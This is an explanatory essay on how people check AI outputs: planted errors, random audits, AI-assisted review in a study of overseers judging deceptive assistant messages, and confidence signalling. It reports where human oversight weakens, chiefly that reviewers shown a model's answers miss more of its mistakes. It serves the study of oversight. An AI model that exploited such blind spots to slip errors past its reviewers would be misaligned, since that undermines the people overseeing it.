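Studies of AI users have planted errors mostly to measure checking rather than to improve it. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had altered. The experts caught 44 percent of the altered ratings and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ones. After adjusting for these false alarms, the share of altered ratings they noticed was about 38 percent. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off, so an employer who planted only glaring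 errors would overestimate how well people check.

The experts rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, whether the AI was right (17 percent of ratings) or wrong (21 percent). They may still have considered the AI's ratings, since an expert who spots the AI's mistake has no reason to move towards it.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people each supervised coding agents through six tasks, two of which contained defects that were hard to see. They fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Everyone had encountered defects by the second round, so the improvement is consistent with the idea that seeing errors makes people look harder. But they had also had more practice, the tasks differed in difficulty, and there was no comparison group whose first round had no defects. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how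 many defects people fixed, though people who rated their Python skills highly fixed more.

Planted errors can also discourage people from using a useful tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people used an AI to produce diagrams, and the researchers made it fail 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. Someone who can't tell planted errors from real ones will overestimate how often the system fails. Suppose the analyst's assistant gets 1 percent of summaries wrong and her firm secretly adds errors to another 4 percent. She would see an error rate of about 5 percent and check everything, spending 5 minutes per summary to save an average of 2 minutes. The firm could avoid this by telling her soon afterwards which errors it had planted. It would also have to remove any she missed before the summaries reached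 the accounts.

The stronger reason to plant errors is that they let the analyst estimate her catch rate, which she can't do from a run of clean checks. If she finds 8 of 20 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 64 percent. The estimate is useful only if the planted errors resemble real ones, so some should be omissions.

### Random audits

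In a random audit, a second person rechecks some of the work the analyst has already passed. This gives her a reason to check even when the assistant's errors have little effect on her. In the earlier example, one total in ten was wrong and she spent only 20 minutes apologizing for a mistake, so each 5-minute check saved her an average of 2 minutes, a net loss of 3.

If the firm audits one summary in ten and penalises her for errors she let through, the penalty has to be worth 300 minutes to offset those 3 minutes, because only one summary in a hundred is both wrong and audited. If it penalises her for not opening the spreadsheet, 30 minutes is enough. The difference grows as the assistant improves. If only one summary in a hundred were wrong, the penalty for missed errors would have to be about a hundred times the penalty for skipped checks.

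Auditing whether people checked therefore takes far fewer resources, but it rewards them for opening the file even if they miss the error. Several of the Berlin students opened every necessary reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis. A firm could audit mostly for skipped checks and plant a few errors to find out whether the checks work.

The case for auditing how AI users check outputs rests on this kind of reasoning and on the older finding about accountability. The payment experiments are the closest to a test of audits, but everyone in the paid groups knew that every answer would count. An audit covers only a few outputs, often long after the analyst has forgotten them, so it may have a weaker effect.

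### AI help with checking

People could also use AI to help them check. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this with 416 online workers and 3,957 questions like those that come up in overseeing AI. For example, workers had to decide whether an assistant's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Sampura Research led the study, with co-authors from institutions including Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute.

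Some workers answered alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and without the model's confidence. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. It was right on 62.5 percent of questions without help and 61.7 percent with it. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, the human answer was right 36.7 percent of the time without help and 20.6 percent with it.

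Both results can be true because the help had opposite effects on two groups of questions. Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent of the questions, so the results for every 1,000 questions look like this:

| | People right without help | People right with help |
|---|---|---|
| 653 questions Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| 347 questions Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 questions | 625 | 617 |

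With help, people gave 48 more right answers where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong, a net loss of 8 in 1,000. Average accuracy hardly changed, but people's answers became more like Sonnet's. That is a serious loss if their job is to catch Sonnet's mistakes, because a reviewer adds nothing by agreeing with it when it is right.

A second kind of help also had this effect, though a company that measured only average accuracy would have missed it. Gemini, Google's model, split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. People's overall accuracy rose to 64.5 percent, but their accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent.

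Offering alternatives did little to protect people from Sonnet's mistakes. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. In one example, a trading agent admitted to its manager that it had considered an insider tip. All three people without help correctly judged the message not deceptive, while all three who saw Sonnet's candidates called it deceptive. The second group was less confident, so they seem to have doubted the answer but accepted it anyway.

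Shi and colleagues don't claim that the help caused the differences, because they collected data for the conditions in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random. Some unaided answers must also have been lucky guesses, since many questions had only two options. On one set of 300 factual questions, accuracy fell by 26 points with Sonnet's candidates, probably partly because the assistant couldn't search the web. Without that set, average accuracy would have risen by a little over one point. Still, the pattern was the same with two models and two kinds of help.

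AI help had better results in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which studied requests for a court to rule against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers who used an assistant that supplied citations were 5.3 percentage points more accurate across 204 paired comparisons, and they worked faster. Their confidence rose only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount. This is encouraging because the source links in Kim and colleagues' experiment raised people's confidence even when the answer was wrong.

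However, the reviewers were checking legal documents, not the AI's own work. Their average accuracy could improve even if they noticed fewer of the assistant's mistakes, as happened with Gemini's help. The citations may have made this less likely by sending reviewers back to the documents. Shi and colleagues point to an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. The analyst might do better with an assistant that opened the spreadsheet at the relevant rows and left her to work out the total, although she would save less time.

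### What an assistant can tell its user

An assistant could make checking easier by stating what it has not verified. If the analyst's assistant had reported that it found no online orders in the branch's file, she would have known where to look. The closest evidence is the jump in detected omissions in the MIT and Accenture experiment, but people had helped identify what was missing there, and an assistant can't report an omission it doesn't notice.

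An assistant could also point to the part of its work most likely to be wrong. Shi and colleagues' data suggest how well a model can do this. For a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73 percent of the time, and Gemini's about 68 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. Suppose one summary in ten is wrong, and the assistant's confidence in right and wrong summaries follows two bell curves of equal width that fit Sonnet's figure. The fifth of the summaries with the lowest confidence would then contain slightly under half of the errors.

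Checking that fifth is much better than checking a random fifth, which would contain only 20 percent of the errors. But an analyst who treated the rest as safe would still miss more than half of the errors. Some errors come with no warning. On 39 unsafe household tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong verdict all five times. The analyst should therefore also check a few of the confident summaries at random.

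Colours that show a model's confidence can be only as informative as the confidence estimates behind them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a randomised trial that combines such colours with a statement of the model's usual accuracy. The trial's main question is whether physicians accept fewer incorrect recommendations. That is a better test than asking whether they find the colours helpful, but a full assessment also requires counting the correct recommendations they reject.

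An assistant may also help by sounding confident only when it has good reason to, since people in Park and colleagues' experiment reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident. But hedging every summary would be no more useful than hedging none, because the analyst could not tell which ones to check.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for their models that cover some of this behaviour. Under Anthropic's constitution, its Claude models should convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. A user's reliance on them is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. An analyst who has worked out that checking isn't worth her time would meet that standard, but one who drifted into skimming might not. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its models should express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. This is close to the decision rule for checking,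 under which a doubt matters only if it makes a check worthwhile.

Even if a model follows these rules, its users may not check any better, because they may ignore its warnings or stop noticing them after a few weeks. None of the trials above compared users of a model that follows the rules with users of one that doesn't. Such a trial would need to include errors that the model states confidently, because those won't come with warnings.
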